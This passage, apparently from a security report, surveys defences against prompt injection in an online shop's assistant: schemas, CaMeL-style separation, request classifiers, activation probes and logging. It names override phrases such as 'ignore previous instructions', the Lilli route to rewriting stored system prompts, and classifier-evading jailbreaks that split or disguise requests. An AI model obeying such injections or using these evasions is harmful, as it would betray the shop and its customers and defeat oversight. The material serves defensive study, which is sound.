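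Gakh and Bahsi ran two pattern matchers over their 11,000 prompts for extracting a system prompt. The first, a scanner in the open-source detection tool Vigil, uses rules written in Yara, a format for describing text patterns. It had a recall of 0.248, so it missed about three-quarters of the attacks. Gakh and Bahsi had expected 0.273, because only three of their 11 attack types contained an undisguised phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". The scanner fell short of that because some prompts used the word "Disobey", which was not in its rules. A similar scanner in another tool, Rebuff, raised no false alarms on 1,000 benign prompts, but it also missed "Disobey" and had a recall of only 0.33.

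Adding "Disobey" to the rules would help only until an attacker chose another synonym. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Broader patterns can flag harmless messages. For example, a rule that looks for "ignore" near "previous" will catch a customer who writes "please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt". Learned filters, which score a request's meaning instead of its exact words, handle synonyms better but also make errors. A WAF is still useful against attacks copied without rewording and against conventional injection aimed at the same server.

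### Rules that do not depend on wording

The shop can enforce some rules without interpreting the customer's text. It can start with a strict schema, which lists the fields a request may contain and the type and length of each. The browser needs to send only a conversation ID, a message and perhaps a photograph, so the server rejects any request that contains anything else. The server takes the system prompt, tool definitions and sampling settings from its own configuration, and loads the earlier turns from its own records after checking that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer.

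A customer can't then forge an assistant turn, add a system message or force the answer into a format that excludes refusal, because the interface has no field for any of these. If the shop wants to offer a choice, such as the language of the reply, the server can accept a code from a short list and look up the matching instruction itself, never copying the customer's text into the system prompt. These restrictions barely limit the shop, since its website doesn't need the other fields. A company that sells direct access to a model can't be so strict, because its customers write their own system prompts.

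Schemas also help on the tool side. If the refund tool accepts only an order number, the model can't choose the amount or the bank account, and the shop's software takes both from the order. But a schema checks only form, so it would accept the number of an order that was never returned. The tool itself therefore has to check authorisation, meaning whether this person may have this action done now. It reads the customer's identity from the login session, not the conversation. Then it checks that the order is theirs, that the warehouse has recorded the return and that nobody has already refunded it.

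*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar case, in which a furniture shop's chatbot can file returns and cancel orders. Customers might persuade a badly built version to return somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by asking for the customer's credentials when the model attempts the action, or by giving each session access to only one customer's data. David C relays a broader rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's product review couldn't issue a refund because of what the review said.

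| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict request schema | Extra fields, such as a system message or an output format | Anything in the message itself |
| System prompt and history held on the server | Forged turns and instructions rewritten in the browser | Injection through messages and fetched text; anyone who can write to the server's database |
| Allow-listed settings | Raised temperature, token bias, forced answers | Attacks that work at normal settings |
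| Authorisation at the tool | Refunds that the records don't support, access to other people's orders | False promises in a reply, false entries in the records, harmful use of permitted actions |

### Lilli: a conventional injection that reached the prompts

Keeping the system prompt on the server protects it only if attackers can't write to where it is stored. In March 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, described a case in which an attacker could. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* concerns Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall had its own AI agent look for weaknesses without a login.

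The agent found public documentation for over 200 API endpoints (addresses that accept requests), 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database and accepted requests as JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name. McKinsey's software handled the values correctly, as parameters, but pasted the field names directly into the SQL command. Error messages repeated those names, which showed the agent how the command was built. After 15 attempts, the agent began receiving live data. CodeWall says its agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

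Developers can't fix this mistake with a placeholder, because a database needs the table and column names to parse a command, and placeholders can stand only for values. They can fix it with an allow-list, where the program compares each incoming field name with the few it expects and writes the column name itself. Automated tools can easily miss the flaw because they usually put their test input in the values. According to CodeWall, neither McKinsey's own scanners nor ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, found it.

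The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall found 95 sets of prompts and model settings, and says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one SQL command in a single request. The assistant might then have given consultants bad advice or ignored its own restrictions, without the attacker having to fool the model. CodeWall doesn't claim to have rewritten any prompt, and describes its testing as limited to verification, so the case doesn't show that anyone used this route to change Lilli's behaviour.

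McKinsey told The Register that it had fixed the problems within hours, and that an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints on March 2, the day after it received the report. The 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files that CodeWall lists are what the agent could have reached, so these figures are compatible with McKinsey's statement if the agent read very little of that data. *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, published by The Decoder, cites the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, who thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated and did not clearly distinguish having access to data from taking it.

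D'Angelo adds in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak* that outsiders cannot confirm every number or step, because CodeWall never published its exact inputs. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, so he too works for a company that sells testing. His reading supports Akamai's side of the argument, since Lilli's weaknesses were missing authentication, unsafe SQL and poor access control, all familiar from ordinary web applications. The AI changed the possible damage, because writing to the database could change what the assistant told thousands of people.

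A database that logs writes would record a change to the system prompt, although CodeWall warns that an altered prompt leaves no trace in the logs. The shop could also compute a short fingerprint of the approved system prompt and compare it with the fingerprint of the one it is about to send. D'Angelo advises companies to manage prompts as controlled configuration, not as ordinary rows that the application can edit. Filtering users' messages to the model would not have helped at Lilli, because the altered instructions would have arrived with the system prompt.

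### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Checks at the tool can't catch every attack, because a customer may be entitled to have an email sent even when an instruction planted in a product review determines what it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, each of which gives up some flexibility.

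In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order, and never reads the results. Text in an order record can't influence a model that doesn't see it, but the assistant also can't answer questions about the record. In another design, an isolated model reads each document separately and may return only a yes or a no. If the shop asks which reviews mention broken legs, a malicious review can falsify only the answer for that review.

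Most of the designs assume that the user is honest, but a shop can't assume that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer one way to protect replies from a dishonest user. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a car and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's message, including the added text, and the model writes its reply from the query result alone.

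The most developed design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that aims to verify plans before they run, summarises how the original works. If a customer asks for a summary of a sofa's reviews by email, the steps would be these:

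1. A planning model sees the customer's request but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and emails the summary to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the reviews and writes the summary. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it wrote.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the labels.

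An instruction in a review to send the customer's address elsewhere can't add a step to a program that already exists. The labels are needed when the program takes a detail from untrusted text. If the customer asks the assistant to forward a receipt to the address in the courier's latest email, the plan is legitimate but the email's author chooses the recipient. Using two separate models wouldn't prevent that, but a policy can, because the label shows that the address came from outside.

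However, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. In the shop, it would protect a customer from a malicious reviewer, but the refund tool would still have to check the warehouse record to protect the shop from a dishonest customer.

### What separation costs

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these results from the original paper, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. On those figures, a company might well accept the cost.

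Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, obtained much worse results with tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. While working on each task, the agent meets at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. They compared several defences, including Progent, which restricts tool calls by rules that it updates as the task proceeds, and DRIFT, which makes a plan but can approve departures from it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

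| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score with them means little, because an agent that can't finish any task gives an attacker little to hijack. The gap between the two benchmarks comes largely from their tasks, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all of AgentDyn's do. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which may have hurt designs that depend on it. They chose four models that were already old at the time, because developers had probably trained newer ones on the standard attack.

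*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It applies the same separation to agents that operate a computer and finds that planning everything beforehand works as long as the planner can foresee the possible states of the screen. When a task is vague, the planner must prepare for many more possibilities, which raises the cost and lowers the success rate. Together, the results suggest that the loss depends mainly on how predictable the work is. A returns desk follows much the same few steps every time, so it would probably lose far less than a general shopping agent.

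*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA-led position paper, argues that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, since even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. It proposes letting a model approve changes, but showing that model only narrow, structured information instead of raw text from outside. It criticises Progent for giving unfiltered tool results to the model that updates its rules, because an attacker could use those results to address the model directly.

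Narisetty and colleagues tried such an attack using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, disguising the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. Ordinary injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The defence reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The team acknowledges that the milder wording may have made the injection less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack.

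Training a model to resist injections reduces its usefulness less. In Li and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama with such training, completed 53% of tasks under attack, and 9% of attacks succeeded. Those attacks followed a fixed template, but Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a low success rate for fixed-template attacks is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who knows the defence.

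Separation also does little to prevent harm that consists only of words. CaMeL does not aim to prevent such harm, so a planted review could still produce a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two indirect ways to leak information past the system. The hardest tasks to protect are those in which untrusted text is supposed to determine the action, such as reading a customer's email and booking whatever collection it requests. CaMeL has the user approve such steps, but people who see many approval requests start approving them without reading.

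## Judging one request at a time

Checks at the tool limit what an attack can achieve, but they don't identify which messages, reviews or emails contain one. A request classifier is a model meant to do this by scoring a single request, alone or together with its response, as malicious or benign. It needs no record of earlier traffic, so a company can use one from the day its assistant launches.

### From training examples to a verdict

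Most makers of request classifiers release the finished model but not the training data. Li and Liu (2024) released both in *InjecGuard*. Some formats that attackers often use, such as CSV files, were rare in the 20 public datasets they gathered, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more injections in 17 formats, including emails, log files and web pages. They used the final collection of 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections to train DeBERTa, a small language model that labels text instead of writing it.

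The classifier computes a single number *f* for each text and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*)).

During training, a text that scores *p* adds a penalty of −ln *p* if it is an attack and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is benign. An attack that scores 0.4 adds 0.9, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes change the classifier most. After training, the operator chooses a threshold, and the gateway (the server that all API traffic passes through) flags any request that scores above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. A fifth of Li and Liu's training texts were attacks, and the share in a shop's traffic is normally far smaller, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack.

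Some classifiers check only the input, and others also check the model's response. LLM Guard, an open-source tool that Gakh and Bahsi tested, offers both. An input check can stop an attack before the model runs, and an output check can show whether the attack worked. A simple output check looks for a canary word that the operator has hidden in the system prompt. If the word appears in a reply, the prompt has leaked. Gakh and Bahsi found that the canary checks in two other tools, Vigil and Rebuff, did not detect leaks effectively.

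Small classifiers accept only short texts. Li and Liu set the limit at 512 tokens, so a conversation of 20,000 tokens needs at least 40 windows. A gateway can overlap the windows so that a short injection fits entirely within at least one, then use the highest score for the whole conversation. But every window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each had a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, the rate for the whole conversation would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Splitting also removes context that might show that a suspicious sentence is harmless.

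A gateway between the shop's server and the company hosting the model can check everything the model will read, including fetched reviews. It can finish the check before forwarding the request, which delays every customer. Alternatively, it can forward the request immediately and hold back the reply and any tool call until the check finishes. This avoids much of the delay, but the shop pays for the model's work on requests that the gateway then blocks.

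### Small fine-tuned classifiers

Many published comparisons come from teams that tested their own detector alongside others. Their results for the other detectors are usually more informative than their results for their own, although a team may have set up a rival's detector badly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares 15 detectors including its own, warns that an unexpectedly low score may come from the code connecting the detector to the test.

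Li and Liu measured recall on attacks from two public benchmarks, PINT and BIPIA, and false alarms on ordinary benign text. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, used 659 synthetic examples, each pairing a user's question with a retrieved document. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) used 524 test cases. Their results for detectors that they did not build were:

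| Detector | Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | PINT and BIPIA attacks, ordinary benign text | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | Synthetic retrieved documents | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | PINT and BIPIA attacks, ordinary benign text | 97.1% | 73.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | Synthetic retrieved documents | 90.0% | 69.0% |
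| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 524 test cases | 44.4% | About 5% |
| LakeraGuard, a commercial service | PINT and BIPIA attacks, ordinary benign text | 53.2% | 9.1% |

The rate of about 5% follows from the 14 false alarms that *The Mirror Design Pattern* counts among roughly 276 benign cases.

The same ProtectAI classifier found about half the attacks in one test and nearly 90% in the other. Many of Rai's attacks contain obvious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which may explain part of the difference. Meta's first Prompt Guard found nearly all the attacks because it flagged most of its inputs. Its successor raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than half the attacks.

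Rai's own detector reached a recall of 99.4% with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, but one language model wrote both its training and test examples. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) raises the same objection to a group of classifiers that report false-positive rates below 1%. One of them had a rate of 0.5% on 465 records from the same collection as its training data. A shop should expect worse figures on its own traffic.

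Gakh and Bahsi did not include a detector of their own in their comparison. They recommend Vigil where false alarms must be as rare as possible and Rebuff for average needs, but their ranking is based on prompt-extraction attacks and may not hold for other injections.

### Harmless text that contains suspicious words

Like broad text patterns, learned classifiers can flag an innocent message because it contains a word such as "ignore". This tendency to react to trigger words in harmless text is called over-defence. Li and Liu, who later published their work under the name PIGuard, built a test called NotInject to measure it. They looked for words that were common in attacks but rare in ordinary requests, removed irrelevant ones using a language model and three human evaluators, and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around the rest. The test has 339 sentences, a third each with one,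 two or three trigger words, and any flag is a false alarm because all the sentences are harmless.

Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these sentences, ProtectAI's classifier 43%, and LakeraGuard 12%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, flagged 0.3%, but it caught only 28% of real attacks. A low flag rate on NotInject therefore means little unless the detector's recall is also known, since a detector that never flags anything would score perfectly.

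The problem comes partly from the training data. If "ignore" appears mainly in attacks, a classifier can reduce its errors by reacting to the word alone. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI's classifier gave most of its weight to that word in a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code. When they added extra injections in 17 formats to their own classifier's training data, it became better at finding attacks, but its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75% to 64%.

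They corrected this by giving the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged was a trigger word. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose to 87%, and recall rose from 76% to 77%. A standard method for breaking such word associations achieved almost the same accuracy on NotInject, but its recall fell to 66%.

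Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the general safety models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged fewer than 4% of the sentences with three trigger words. Granite, a safety model from IBM, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. NotInject has been public since 2024, so some makers may have trained against it.

Other tests still show the problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard's injection scanner on attacks mixed with benign prompts that use adversarial-looking language. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of the benign prompts, the scanner found none of the attacks. At 5%, it found 0.3% of them. *CAPTURE* (2025) places trigger words inside harmless requests written for a particular application. A shop could build a similar test from real messages, because its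 customers have ordinary reasons to write "cancel", "override" and "ignore".

### General language models with a written policy

A general language model can do the same job without special training. The operator writes a policy, sends it to the model with the request and asks whether the request violates it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model for this purpose. When the policy changes, the developer only has to edit the text rather than retrain a classifier. Mozilla's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes a tool that puts the policy in the system message and asks the model to reason before ending with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The shop could therefore forbid promises of compensation, which no general injection detector would treat as an attack.

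These models often misapply the policy. On OpenAI's own test with several policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better on complex tasks. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five policy-reading guards and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking one rule at a time improved the results.

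*LPG* (2026) tested whether such models use the policy. It took requests that broke one rule and removed that rule from the policy, keeping the others, so that the correct verdict became safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave the correct verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply policies, did so in only 36%. It seems to have learned to flag requests that look like typical violations, even when the policy permits them. An operator can run the same test by deleting a rule and sending requests that only this rule forbade.

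*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the search company Perplexity and two universities, is the largest recent comparison between prompted models and a trained classifier. The team collected web pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and made a copy of each page that contained an injection, with the injection removed. They trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of these pairs. Its training adds an extra penalty whenever the attacked page doesn't score higher than its clean copy by a set margin. Because the two pages are otherwise the same, the classifier can't lower this penalty by learning their subject or layout.

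Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 prompted models on another 9,175 pairs. Half the test pages contain an attack, so recall equals twice the accuracy, minus 1, plus the false-positive rate. On that calculation, the results for pages in HTML include:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
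| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 11% | 1.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard was also cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Some of its lead comes from training on the same collection. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when it received the same pages as Markdown, a simpler text format. The prompted models all used one fixed prompt, and different wording might change their balance of misses and false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge more than a quarter of the pages, so an operator using a model this way has to decide how to treat a refusal.

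All these recall figures are probably too high for real traffic. Every page from live browsing entered the collection because an existing classifier or pattern matcher had flagged it. It stayed only if at least four of six votes, two each from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified an injection. The test therefore omits attacks that these detectors missed.

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the prompted models an ordinary task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks. A separate check can therefore help even if the shop uses the same model for both jobs. The check may also be open to injection because it reads the attacker's text, and Gakh and Bahsi found a way to evade the model-based check in Rebuff.

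### Classifiers that read the exchange as it is written

Some requests make sense only when read with the reply. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, to stop jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content.

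*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past that arrangement. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking material, such as a set of program functions, and have the model put it together. An attacker can also have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the response means little without the prompt. The disguise can make the model less capable. Two attacks that fragmented the request and obscured the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

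Anthropic's newer exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks the response in small batches of tokens as the model generates it, so it can assess each part of the answer in light of the question and stop the response midway. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The production system also reads the model's internal activations and uses the larger classifier only for suspicious exchanges.

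| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection, because attackers found so few jailbreaks. If the first two systems were equally strong and every query were an independent attempt, a split of jailbreaks at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their rebuilt version of that system had a refusal rate of only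 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore predates the exchange classifier.

These figures come from Anthropic's own tests and apply to weapons-related content. The classifiers would not flag a false claim about a returned lamp. A shop could train an exchange classifier on its own rules, but it would have to measure the performance again.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

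While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A detector can use these numbers instead of reading the text again. The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a score.

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Their probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single unusual word can't trigger it. Training gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, since a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, the probe performed almost as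 well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A probe needs examples of attacks to learn from. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, proposed a method in April 2026 that needs only 200 clean examples. It measures how abruptly the activations change between one layer and the next:

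1. The detector takes the activations for the last token of the input and subtracts each layer's values from those of the next layer.
2. It compares each difference δⱼ with the average μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ from the clean examples. The layer's score is √(Σⱼ ((δⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²), so a change counts for more where clean inputs hardly vary.
3. It puts the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them into one distance, allowing for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together.
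4. If the distance is greater than that of about 90% of the clean examples, the service returns a standard refusal before the model writes anything.

Min and colleagues tested this on prompt injections with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They used 100 examples from an email assistant and 100 from an assistant that answers programming questions. The detector found every injection written as ordinary text. It also found every injected piece of malicious code in the email examples, where code looked out of place. Among programming questions, the results for injected code depended on the model:

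| Model | Injected code found |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% |

Min and colleagues attribute the differences to model size, but four models are too few to separate the effects of size and design. The detector measures how unusual an input is, so malicious code may be harder to detect where code is a normal input. It can also flag harmless requests that are unusual. The false-positive rate in the injection tests was 13% to 19%, above the method's 10% target. At a rate of 15%, a shop with 10,000 honest conversations a day would refuse 1,500 of them.

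The clean examples must also come from the service that the detector protects, because calibration on general instructions did not carry over to the email or programming assistants. In their tests on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training, Min and colleagues included attackers who knew about the method. They did not test such attackers for other kinds of attack. The method is too inaccurate to block requests alone, but it reduced processing speed by less than 0.1%, so it might be useful as one signal among several.

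### Delay, and who can run each design

| Design | Reported delay or cost | Can an outside gateway run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned classifier | Typically about 15 to 50 milliseconds | Yes |
| Language model with a written policy | Often several seconds if it reasons first | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | About 50% more computing than separate prompt and response classifiers | Yes, if both the request and the reply pass through it |
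| Activation-based detector | Little extra computing | No, unless the same company runs the model |

Average delays can hide slow cases. On *The Mirror Design Pattern*'s test, Prompt Guard 2 took 49 milliseconds on average, but one request in 20 took at least 324. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, reports a median of 53 milliseconds and 571 for the slowest 5%. Hardware and software also affect the delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* timed a detector with a billion parameters at 20.5 milliseconds and a smaller one at 37.2.

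Reasoning makes a check slower because the model has to write its explanation before the verdict. Rai's detector took 293 to 404 milliseconds for a single request, mostly for this reason. Rai also reports an average of 37 milliseconds per item when the detector processes 32 together, but this would not help a customer waiting for one reply. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a policy-reading model with 4 billion parameters, mentions a delay of 7.45 seconds in one comparison. According to TechInformed, OpenAI cautions that computing needs and delay can limit the constant use of gpt-oss-safeguard.

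An outside gateway has access to text but not activations. Probes and layerwise fingerprints need activations, so only the company running the model can use them, whether that is the provider or a business hosting an open model itself. Anthropic's production system relies on a probe, so a gateway can copy the exchange classifier but probably can't run it with as little compute. The gateway would also have to hold back each part of a reply until the classifier had checked it.

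The gateway still benefits from the shop's own knowledge, because it can apply the shop's policy and attach an account number to each alert.

### What a single request does not contain

"Please refund order 4417" is a proper request from the customer who bought and returned the goods, but an attack if another customer sends it to take the money. The text is the same in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score, however much it is trained. The gateway could add the customer's identity and order history to the input, but the refund tool can compare those records exactly, without a classifier.

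The surrounding text can also change what an instruction means. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article that an assistant has fetched. Rai made 120 pairs of examples in which the same sentence was harmless in one document and malicious in another. Rai's detector, which reads the user's question together with the document, judged both examples correctly in 75% of the pairs. ProtectAI's classifier, which read only the document, did so in 54%, and Prompt Guard in 9%. These figures need caution because a larger model's independent check contradicted at least one label in roughly half the pairs. In the main test, leaving out the user's question lowered recall only from 99.4% to 98.7%.

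Rai also tried the detector on false information that contains no instructions. The detector flagged two of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of invented facts written to make an assistant give a wrong answer.

Attacks spread over several messages also escape a classifier that judges each message separately. A customer might ask which staff can approve refunds, then how they usually word an approval, and later paste a fake approval with that wording into the chat. A new employee could ask both questions for ordinary reasons.

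## Recording traffic and learning what normal use looks like

When a customer asks how staff word an approval and then sends a fake one, a detector can connect the two messages only if the shop has kept both. The detector also needs data on how often honest customers ask such questions. The shop therefore needs a log of its traffic and a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal use to compare new activity against.

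### What the log has to contain

David C of the NCSC advises operators to work out in advance what an attacker might want from their system and what its normal operation looks like. They should then log enough to tell the two apart, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool use and API calls. OWASP adds the caller's identity, the session, the model version, errors, and anything that a filter detected or blocked. For the customer who invents a warehouse confirmation, a record of one message and the assistant's response to it could look like this:

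| Field | Recorded value | What the shop can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and record number | October 5, 2026, 14:02:31; 88213 | The order of events |
| Caller | Customer c-7f3a, logged in | Other activity by the same customer |
| Session | s-5521, sixth message | The rest of the conversation |
| Endpoint | Send message | Whether this caller normally uses it |
| Model and system prompt | Version name; fingerprint of the prompt | Whether either has changed |
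| Settings | Temperature 0.3; limit of 400 tokens | Whether the browser supplied any of them |
| Input | Full text of the claim about the warehouse | What the customer asserted |
| Fetched content | Order record 4417, third version, last edited by the warehouse system | Where a planted instruction came from |
| Tool calls | Refund, order 4417; rejected because no return is on record | What the assistant tried to do |
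| Output | Full text: the refund is on its way | Whether the reply matches the tool's result |
| Refusal | No | How often the assistant turns this customer down |
| Errors | One, from the refund tool | Repeated failures |
| Tokens | 38 in the new message; 4,310 read in total; 46 written | Unusual length or cost |

The refund tool worked correctly here, but the assistant still promised the money. Only a log that holds both the tool's result and the reply shows this. The log also needs a separate token count for each new message, because the total grows with the conversation even when the customer's messages are short. Some APIs mark refusals in their responses. If an API doesn't, the shop's software has to classify the replies, and its mistakes will affect the statistics.

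The model version matters because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check asked for the probabilities of a single token, so a lasting shift suggested that the model had changed. The results for nine of the providers include 37 likely changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. There were none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and 11 at the 71 run by Chutes. If refusals double overnight, a shop that runs such a check can tell whether its customers or its model changed. OWASP also recommends logging the operator's own changes, such as a new system prompt or an altered filter.

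An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence, so OWASP recommends storing logs where the agent cannot modify them and signing them so that later changes can be detected. The signature should cover the input, the model version and the settings as well as the reply, because a model can answer the same input differently each time and a signature on the reply alone proves little.

### What failed attempts reveal

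David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls and API calls can reveal its early stages. The 15 attempts by CodeWall's agent on Lilli might have revealed that attack early. At the shop, the strict schema and the checks inside the refund tool also produce this evidence. The shop can count each rejection without interpreting anyone's words.

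Honest customers cause failures too, mostly by mistyping an order number, so the log should record the reason for each failure. Five "order not found" errors suggest a typing problem, while five attempts on orders that belong to other people deserve a closer look. Some attackers cause no failures. OWASP notes that prompt injection doesn't always involve trial and error, because attackers can reuse inputs that already work elsewhere.

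### Privacy and short retention

Customers give a support assistant their names and addresses, and sometimes details about their health. A log of everything they write is useful to an investigator but also to a thief, as the exposure of Lilli's stored chats showed. Privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what data a company may collect and how long it may keep it. *BacAlarm* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites such restrictions as one reason researchers lack labelled records of linked requests. Another reason is that many systems skip this kind of logging to save computing time.

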